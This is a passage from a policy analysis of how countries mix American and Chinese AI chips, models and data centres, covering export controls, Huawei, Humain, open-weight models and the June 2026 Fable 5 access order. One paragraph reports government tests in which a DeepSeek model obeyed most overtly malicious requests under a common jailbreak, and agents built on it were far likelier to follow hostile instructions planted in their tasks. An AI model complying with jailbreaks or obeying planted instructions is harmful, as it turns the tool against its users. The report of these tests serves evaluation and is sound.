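The strictness of the guidance is open to argument. Bloomberg Law reported that the accompanying announcement described using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" as a violation, while the guidance itself warns only that such use "risks violating" the controls. It tells buyers to confirm with the supplier that the necessary licences exist. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* treats the guidance as a prohibition for American and foreign companies alike, with none of the usual licence exceptions. Malaysia's government evidently took the risk seriously, because it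 disowned its Huawei project a week after the warning.

### Huawei's supply problem

A government willing to take the legal risk might still not get the chips. In September 2026 Huawei could not make enough to meet demand in China and had recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, more than 50 times the number planned for the Malaysian project.

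Huawei's plans abroad are tentative. It was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt in September. In June the head of its Latin American cloud business said the company was studying whether to use Ascend chips in the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). He gave no timeline and described the 950 chip family as "still in the early stages" of deployment even in China.

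Huawei's Ascend chips also trail Nvidia's best. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, then rely more on Chinese chips to run them. A foreign buyer could therefore expect an Ascend cluster to run a model well enough to answer users' questions, but training a large model on one would be riskier.

ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies have overtaken Nvidia in their home market. That is weak evidence of how they would compete in Brazil or Malaysia, because Nvidia cannot sell its most advanced chips directly in China. Huawei plans to sell the Ascend 960 from 2027 and the 970 from 2028, and says each generation will double the computing power of the one before. Huawei's chips are a poor fallback for most countries now, but they could become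 a good one if the company keeps to that schedule and builds enough factories.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, is the clearest example of using American and Chinese components at different layers. It has American permission to buy tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, and in September 2026 it launched humain-m3, a model based on Chinese technology. Humain offers the model through Humain Node, a platform that carries models from several developers.

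The model has 428 billion parameters and builds on MiniMax-M3, an open model that the Chinese company MiniMax released in June, according to *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The developers trained it further on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic text. Humain says the model had the highest average score of the leading models tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks.

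Middle East AI News (2026) describes the strategy behind Humain Node as making models interchangeable while keeping the same underlying computing, data and security systems. The other models Humain could use include ALLaM, its own Arabic family, and those of the French developer Mistral, with which it has a deal worth hundreds of millions of euros. In 2025 Humain announced that it was also hosting OpenAI's open-weight models in Saudi Arabia, on chips from the American company Groq.

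By contrast, Humain's known chip suppliers, Nvidia, Groq and AMD, are all American. Humain and AMD launched a ready-made system for Saudi businesses in August 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch 'AI in a Box' to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). Having several suppliers protects Humain against a shortage or price rise at one of them, but a change in US export policy could affect them all.

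Humain also depends on MiniMax more than one might expect for a model described as "open". Humain's announcement, as printed by GDN Online, describes the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax", so the Chinese company did much of the work. Humain plans to publish the weights under MiniMax's licence after safety training. Middle East AI News does not identify the chips used for the model. The type of chip matters legally because if a Chinese company trained a model on American chips in a Saudi data centre, the data centre could come under the US controls.

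### Why open-weight models are the easiest layer to mix

The weights of an open Chinese model are a file of numbers. Once a developer has downloaded the file, the model works without any connection to China, and the supplier cannot raise its price or switch it off. The developer can run it on rented American chips and adapt it with local data. If a better model appears, the developer can reuse the data and most of the application but must repeat the adaptation and testing.

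This also suits Chinese companies that are short of chips. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing a model's weights "unlocks" computing capacity that other companies have paid for. American export controls thus give Chinese developers an extra reason to release models that run well on American chips.

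Many developers are using Alibaba's Qwen models. In August 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, counted 151,448 published derivatives, or modified versions, of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Its report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the growth of Qwen derivatives at roughly 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of the year. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months. Google's models had 418 million downloads in 2026, and Meta's had 227 million.

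These numbers measure developer activity and are a poor measure of how many people use a model. A derivative counts the same whether it serves millions of users or is an abandoned student project. The third-largest source of derivatives is an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-adapt copies of other people's models. One automated system can also download the same file many times.

Actual traffic gives a different, though partial, picture. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay to use many different models, the Chinese share of traffic rose from under 15 percent to over 54 percent in a year, according to CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026). That figure excludes large customers that buy directly from OpenAI or Google. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026) found early in the year that Qwen dominated among Chinese models,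 with some contribution from DeepSeek, while adoption of Kimi and MiniMax was "quite limited".

Western companies' use of Chinese models suggests that customers are not choosing them for political reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen for document-review tasks it had previously run on the American model Claude, and the legal technology company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3.

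### African developers and governments

Munga (2026) argues in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers' turn to Chinese open-weight models "should not be read as choosing China". The developers often choose models on price, access and fit, and would switch if American companies offered something better.

Her best example is Sunflower, a multilingual model from the Ugandan developer Sunbird AI. Sunbird built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train and need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read well. Sunbird could switch without persuading Alibaba to release it from a contract or replacing a data centre.

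Sunflower shows that a country can switch quickly between American and Chinese models, which no country has found easy to do with chips. But this is one developer's experience, and other switches may not be as easy. A bank that had tested a model for thousands of tasks would have to repeat much of that testing.

African governments have mixed suppliers mostly by using American ones for some projects and Chinese ones for others. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy calls for an "Africa-centric, development-oriented and inclusive approach", which favours neither power. Chen and Sukhatme, in *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*, find that the continent's leading AI countries "mix and match". In Kenya, farmers diagnose crop diseases with a tool from Penn State University, and IBM's technology supports reforestation. Chinese universities work with African ones on pest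 detection, and China promised 20 digital infrastructure projects across the continent for 2025 to 2027.

Chen and Sukhatme call this deliberate hedging by governments, but that may give governments too much credit, since many of the examples come from companies and universities pursuing their own interests. A Kenyan farming app and a Chinese-funded network can also coexist without sharing any components. These cases therefore show that African countries can deal with both powers, but not that American and Chinese products work well together.

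Data centres involve larger commitments. Senegal opened a national data centre near Dakar in 2021 with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, and its president ordered ministries to move government data there. This brought the data back from foreign servers, but replacing Huawei would mean moving it again. Kenya has a Huawei-equipped data centre at Konza, and in 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data centre in the country. South Africa has cloud data centres from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Huawei, so its companies can already compare American and Chinese offers locally.

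Chan and Tang (2026) report in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* that AidData has found official Chinese grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya are among the top recipients. AidData includes projects that merely use or enable AI.

### The limits of open weights

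A country that uses an open model still needs chips to run it. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of humain-m3 would take up about 856 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an operator would need at least 11 of them just to hold the model. Compression can roughly halve that number. A small Gemma model can run on a phone instead, but it is less capable.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, build this dependence into a theoretical model of AI sovereignty, a state's ability to run and govern the AI it depends on. They treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and write a country's control over its models, capped at 1, as:

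M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC

Here x is spending on models and a is how productive that spending is. D and C are the country's capacities in data and computing, each between 0 and 1, and θ is how strongly they reinforce each other. Because the formula multiplies D by C, good data adds little without computing power. With D at 0.8, raising C from 0.2 to 0.8 raises D × C from 0.16 to 0.64.

The equation expresses an assumption, and nobody has measured its parameters for Saudi Arabia or Uganda. In it, computing capacity (C) rises with spending regardless of whose law governs the chips, so Humain would score well on C even though Washington could withhold its next shipment. The model includes foreign exposure only in a separate, general term for openness.

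Beijing could also restrict later versions of Chinese models. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. An ordinary version of Qwen does not obviously belong to either group. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

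China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, so the Qwen and DeepSeek weights that countries have downloaded would remain available. New open releases that contain restricted technology would go through simplified licensing. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that some transfers already require advance registration.

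This distinction could work against countries that want independence. If Beijing applied the controls strictly, foreign users might be able to rent new Chinese models but not download them, leaving them dependent on Chinese companies' servers. Companies may also withhold weights for commercial reasons, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. American and French open models would reduce the loss. Chan and Tang report that Mistral's October 2026 model outperforms some advanced Chinese ones.

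The remaining concern is how the models behave in use. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models. Given a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents using that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those using the American models to follow hostile instructions planted in their tasks.

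The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad. Critics such as the open-model developer Eric Hartford objected that the centre had found no back door or hidden transfer of data, and that weak safeguards are a different problem from spying. Both points are fair, but a ministry that lets an agent read its email should still care about the hijacking result. DeepSeek has since replaced those models, so a buyer should repeat the tests on the version it plans to use.

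Censorship can affect more than political answers. Chen and Sukhatme note that DeepSeek's chatbot avoids subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the repression of Uyghurs. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously flawed code in 19 percent of ordinary trials and in 27 percent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an unintended effect of the model's political training. Users of open weights can at least try to correct such behaviour. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

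## The arguments for staying between the two and for choosing one

Hedging costs money and may annoy both powers, so a government needs a good reason to do it. The case for it rests on four premises: that rivalry gets uncommitted countries better terms, that a second supplier protects them if the first cuts them off, that most development work does not need the best models, and that neither power can force its customers to buy only from it. Some of these premises hold much better for models than for chips.

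### Bargaining power

Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told Chan and Tang that Beijing has to court third countries because it is still building a coalition, whereas Washington already has a powerful network of allies. He thinks this gives "swing countries" power. Kazakhstan is the best example, since it has attracted large investments from both sides. But those investments don't show that Kazakhstan got better terms by staying between the two powers, because foreign investors would want its critical minerals and cheap electricity regardless of its diplomacy.

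Two Gulf states gained by moving closer to Washington. Qatar joined Pax Silica and agreed to American oversight of its data centres. In November 2026 it won access to chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The UAE got easier terms. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that from July the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, could import advanced chips without a licence. That makes the UAE an exception among the Gulf monarchies, and the summary of the November chip rule does not mention withdrawing the exemption. By contrast, the five countries the November rule singled out all deal with both powers.

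This comparison is only suggestive, because the Bureau of Industry and Security chose the five for their diversion risk, not their diplomacy. It listed Singapore, which had been in Pax Silica since the coalition's launch, but not India, which buys from Russia and has not ruled out Chinese models.

The UAE isn't a clear example of alignment either. Domino Theory, a news site, notes that in December 2025, seven months before Washington eased the chip controls, the Chinese air force announced it would attend joint training in the UAE. The Commerce Department justified the change by citing Emirati help against Iran, trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who opposed it, pointed out instead that an Emirati royal behind G42 had bought 49 percent of a Trump family crypto company. On either account, the UAE got good terms because it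 had a lot to offer.

Small states without minerals, spare energy or a large market have much less to offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised Washington to concentrate its support on a handful of strategically important markets, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya. A country like Togo would probably not make that list. It can offer to sign a declaration or vote a certain way at the United Nations, but so can many other governments. Small states get Chinese funding for AI projects, but that doesn't show that rivalry improved their terms.

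On the other hand, hedging is easy for a small state. It can download an open-weight model without negotiating with anyone, and it buys too few chips for the American limits on serving Chinese customers to matter much. So a small state may still have good reasons to hedge other than bargaining power.

### Insurance against a cut-off

The clearest evidence that countries can lose access to a foreign supplier's AI comes from June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using two models made by the American company Anthropic. These were Fable 5, its most powerful public model, and Mythos 5, a more advanced model for cybersecurity. Winter-Levy (2026) notes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries.

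Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, and covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night, including Americans. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* explains that blocking only foreigners was impractical on a service that many customers share. By several accounts, the order was the first US export control aimed at specific AI models rather than hardware.

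The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns. Foreign customers were not involved in the dispute and received no warning.

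On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. On 30 June, after a review, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The controls had lasted 18 days. Access to Fable 5 began returning the next day, though the model would fall back to an older one, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding, according to the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026). Around the same time, according to Winter-Levy, the government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, and later removed that restriction.

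Alignment with the United States would not have helped, because a British hospital lost Fable 5 just as a Brazilian one did. But customers didn't need a Chinese supplier, since Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept working. The episode is therefore strong evidence for having a second model ready, but weaker evidence that it should be Chinese. A Chinese model would matter more if Washington restricted all the leading American developers at once, and in June it restricted new models from two of them.

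Whether a second supplier is worth having depends on how its cost compares with the loss it would prevent. On average, it pays if:

p × L × s > c

Here p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, L is the loss a cut-off would cause, s is the share of that loss the second supplier would avert, and c is the yearly cost of keeping that supplier ready.

Suppose a country's hospitals and tax offices depend on one closed American model, with a Chinese open-weight model on local servers as a backup. The numbers here are invented. Each year there is a 5 percent chance of a year-long cut-off, which would cause a $200 million loss, and the backup would avert 60 percent of that loss. The backup is then worth 0.05 × $200 million × 0.6, or $6 million a year. If it costs $4 million a year, the country should keep it.

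The answer depends heavily on how long the cut-off lasts. If the loss builds up evenly, an 18-day interruption would cost about $10 million, and insurance against a 5 percent chance of it would be worth only $300,000 a year. That might pay for testing a second model and rehearsing the switch, but not for a second data centre. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig recommended the cheaper kind of preparation, advising companies to find every system that calls a frontier model and be ready to reroute or disable it.

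The test also gives a different result for chips. Huawei is short of chips, so a country that lost access to Nvidia's might replace very few of them. If a Chinese supplier could avert only 10 percent of the $200 million loss, the insurance would be worth $1 million a year, well below the $4 million cost. Delays are also a more common problem with chips than outright cut-offs. A backup model would not have shortened the Gulf's wait for chips after President Trump visited in May 2025. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, "the chips did not flow" until Washington authorised the first large sales that November.

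A more serious objection is that hedging may itself make a cut-off more likely. In the example, suppose that keeping a Chinese supplier as a backup raised the yearly risk of a cut-off from 5 to 8 percent. Without the backup, the country would lose an average of $10 million a year. With it, the country would lose 40 percent of $16 million, or $6.4 million, and pay $4 million for the backup, for a total of $10.4 million, so the backup would cost more than it saves. It would break even if it raised the risk to 7.5 percent.

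Nobody knows these probabilities, and one episode is not enough to estimate them. Running a downloaded Chinese model probably adds little risk, because American companies do it too. Installing Huawei chips probably adds much more, given the American guidance against them. Still, if a cut-off would close its hospitals, a government may reasonably pay more than the average loss to guard against it, as people do when they insure their houses.

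### Whether countries need the best models

A country that can't get the best models may lose little. Singh, writing about a December 2025 dialogue that Carnegie India held with India's foreign ministry, argues that developing countries should work together on practical applications instead of competing with the United States and China on frontier models. For a clinic transcribing a doctor's notes or a farm office answering questions about blight, a cheap model that works well in the local language may be more useful than the strongest one available.

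India's experience supports this indirectly. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (2026) finds that the country is building AI computing power faster than it can use it, and much of its domestic capacity sits idle despite subsidised prices. This evidence concerns computing power, not model quality, but if users are not taking up cheap capacity, something else is holding back adoption, and a slightly better model would probably not fix it.

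The opposing view is that falling behind harms a country's growth and security. Winter-Levy's analysis depends on how fast the best AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the means and a motive to restrict access, and the world divides into AI haves and have-nots. Developers could widen the gap by learning to block distillation, in which a weaker model is trained on a stronger model's outputs.

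For now the gap is fairly small, since the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. How much this matters depends on the use. If a ministry using AI to advise farmers got each improvement six months late, the delay would do little harm. The same delay would be more dangerous for a central bank defending its payment system, because an attacker with a stronger model could find flaws that the bank's own tools missed. A model that was excellent last year may no longer be enough for cybersecurity, because a country needs to keep up with its attackers.

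The growth argument is harder to assess. If stronger models mostly help with research and advanced software, a country with a large software industry, such as India, has more to lose without them than one that mainly needs better public services. If AI begins to do most skilled work, the loss could be large everywhere.

But a hedging country does not have to give up American models. It can pay for Fable or GPT where it needs the best model and run Qwen elsewhere. The quality gap hurts it only if Washington cuts off its access or makes it choose, so the gap mostly determines the size of the loss in the insurance test. That loss is probably small for school tutoring and large for cyber defence, so a country with limited money should first secure its access to models for cyber defence.

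### Whether either power can enforce exclusivity

Pax Silica is non-binding, and Kazakhstan joined both it and WAICO. The declaration's language is also broad enough that a government can agree with it and still buy from Chinese companies such as Alibaba. When Qatar signed in January 2026, the State Department's statement affirmed a "new geopolitical consensus that economic security is national security" (quoted in Middle East Eye, 2026).

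Washington's power comes mainly from chip licences, which it can approve, delay or refuse without using Pax Silica. The Bureau of Industry and Security also lists penalties for countries and companies involved in evading the November rule. Countries can face trade restrictions. Penalties for foreign companies include temporary export bans and being added to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods.

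Yet these powers don't require a country to deal only with the United States. The rule limits who may use American chips. It does not forbid a country to join WAICO, borrow from a Chinese bank or run a Chinese model. But officials will review applications for data centres serving Chinese companies case by case, so they could hold a country's Chinese ties against it without saying so, and the country would find that hard to prove.

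Washington can also apply pressure outside AI. In Americas Quarterly's *Latin America's Opportunity in the AI Race*, the Argentine economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati asks readers to imagine Mexico adopting Chinese AI standards while sharing a 2,000-mile border with a country that regards those standards as a security threat. He notes that Mexico's factories rely on Chinese supply chains, so it can't easily cut ties with China either.

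Beijing has much less leverage than Washington, except over countries that owe it money. So neither power can make countries use only its technology at every layer of the AI stack, but Washington comes close for advanced chips.

This weakens the bargaining argument somewhat. If a country's promise of loyalty is hard to enforce, neither power should offer much in return. Washington has a good reason to reward countries for meeting conditions it can check, such as providing a list of who uses each data centre, and Qatar's deal includes such conditions.

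### Aligning with Washington

The best argument for aligning with the United States is that it controls advanced chips and the strongest models, which are the hardest things to replace. A country that wants to host large data centres can't get enough chips from China at any price. It may therefore do better to accept American conditions early than to keep its freedom to choose between suppliers when only one can supply enough chips. In addition to the Qatar deal, Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). If AI progress speeds up and the frontier premium grows, access to American technology will become even more valuable.

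Countries that align early could also get better terms. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, argues that the United States has a limited and probably shrinking opportunity to shape how AI spreads. If so, Washington should be willing to offer more now than in a few years.

Much of the writing in favour of alignment, however, is about what is good for the United States. CSIS's *The United States, Argentina, and Seizing the Moment for American AI* promises Argentina growth, digital skills and services for people who lack them. It also advocates making American AI the standard across Latin America, and suggests that Argentina could commit to supporting US positions in global AI forums. Argentina should weigh that commitment against the promised benefits. In Americas Quarterly's *The Battle for Latin America's AI Future* (2026), two experts urge the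 United States to pursue "strategic displacement" of Chinese technology by providing credible alternatives. This would help Latin American buyers to the extent that the alternatives are good, but its purpose is to curb China.

Meridian International Center's *Betting on Billions of Builders* argues that countries need partnerships to achieve sovereignty, because building national infrastructure takes so much money and time that a country attempting it may fall further behind. The centre also warns American partners against extractive or exploitative deals. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Chan and Tang that aligning with the United States may be vital for Britain and Germany, which lack powerful frontier models of their own. They added that access would still depend on "the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

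The main weakness of alignment is that an aligned country may get more chips but still has no protection if the US government changes its mind. The Fable 5 order made no exception for allies. A future order might, since Winter-Levy expects allies to lobby for a tiered system that keeps their government agencies connected. But nobody has yet promised such a system, so a government that aligned for that reason would be taking a risk.

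### Leaning towards Beijing

Majueran (2026) argues in *China's AI approach offers the Global South partnership over dependency* that China treats AI as a public good and that Silicon Valley's profit-driven model locks countries into dependency. The article appeared on a Chinese diplomacy website, so it is advocacy for Beijing's position. Alberto Lemma of ODI Global, a London think tank, makes a more measured version of the argument to Chan and Tang. He says China's open-source approach lets countries rely less on the United States, and that China has been funding developing countries' own AI ecosystems.

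Beijing keeps adding to its offer. At the BRICS summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source community for cooperation on language models, applications and training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026), published by a Chinese business school. A poor country that needs a modest data centre and trained staff may benefit more from such help than from a licence to buy 100,000 Nvidia chips that it couldn't power or pay for.

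A country does not have to lean towards Beijing to use open Chinese models. India, for example, can run Qwen while belonging to Pax Silica. Leaning politically towards Beijing mainly adds finance, equipment and training, so a government should judge it on the loan terms. Levy Yeyati warns that Latin American countries that adopted the Chinese model wholesale would risk swapping one form of dependence for another. The case for leaning towards Beijing is therefore strongest for a country with few other lenders and little need for advanced chips, and weak for Brazil or Malaysia.

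### Pooling resources and buying from third suppliers

A country might also reduce its dependence on both powers. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (CSIS), argues that Global South countries are gaining new choices as China, India and the Gulf states expand their technology offerings. She presents this as a challenge to American leadership, but it benefits the buyers. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, uses the examples of India and the UAE to argue that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries but that dependence on the United States or China is not inevitable.

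The new suppliers offer different things. A senior Indian official said India was willing to share its AI models with the Global South, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Open Its AI Tools to the Global South* (2025). France has Mistral's models. The Gulf states have computing power to sell. *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, recommends that Europe turn to them to diversify its providers.

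Third suppliers give buyers real independence in models but much less in chips. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that the Emirati company G42 chose chips from the American company Cerebras for a supercomputer it agreed to deploy in India. An Indian customer can bargain with G42, but US export law still applies to the machine. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told Chan and Tang that perhaps no country besides the United States and China can build the very largest models.

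Developing countries could gain scale by pooling their resources. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) described India's AI summit as a chance to try new forms of cooperation between them. The main obstacle is money. ORF Middle East, a think tank, puts India's national AI programme at $1.25 billion over five years and all funding for African AI start-ups since 2019 at $803 million. Together that is about a fifth of the planned investment in Kazakhstan's data-centre valley. Pooled funds of this size could pay for shared data, testing and modest models, but not for a rival to Nvidia or OpenAI.

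Levy Yeyati's proposal of "digital non-alignment" for Latin America suits those limits. He wants a regional consortium to share research costs, common standards to make changing suppliers easier, and joint rules for government purchasing so that neither power can push a single government into an exclusive deal. His working example is LatamGPT, a language model project led by Chile's national AI centre. Regional institutions control its training data, evaluation and plans, while its infrastructure combines services from Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei.

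Joint purchasing could give small states some of the bargaining power they lack alone. Cloud providers would have reason to compete for ten governments buying together, and those governments could insist on the right to move their data out. But they would have to want the same thing. Brazil wants to regulate large technology companies more firmly, while CSIS is urging Argentina to adopt American AI and support American positions abroad. If Argentina took that advice, a regional purchasing group would lose one of its largest potential members.
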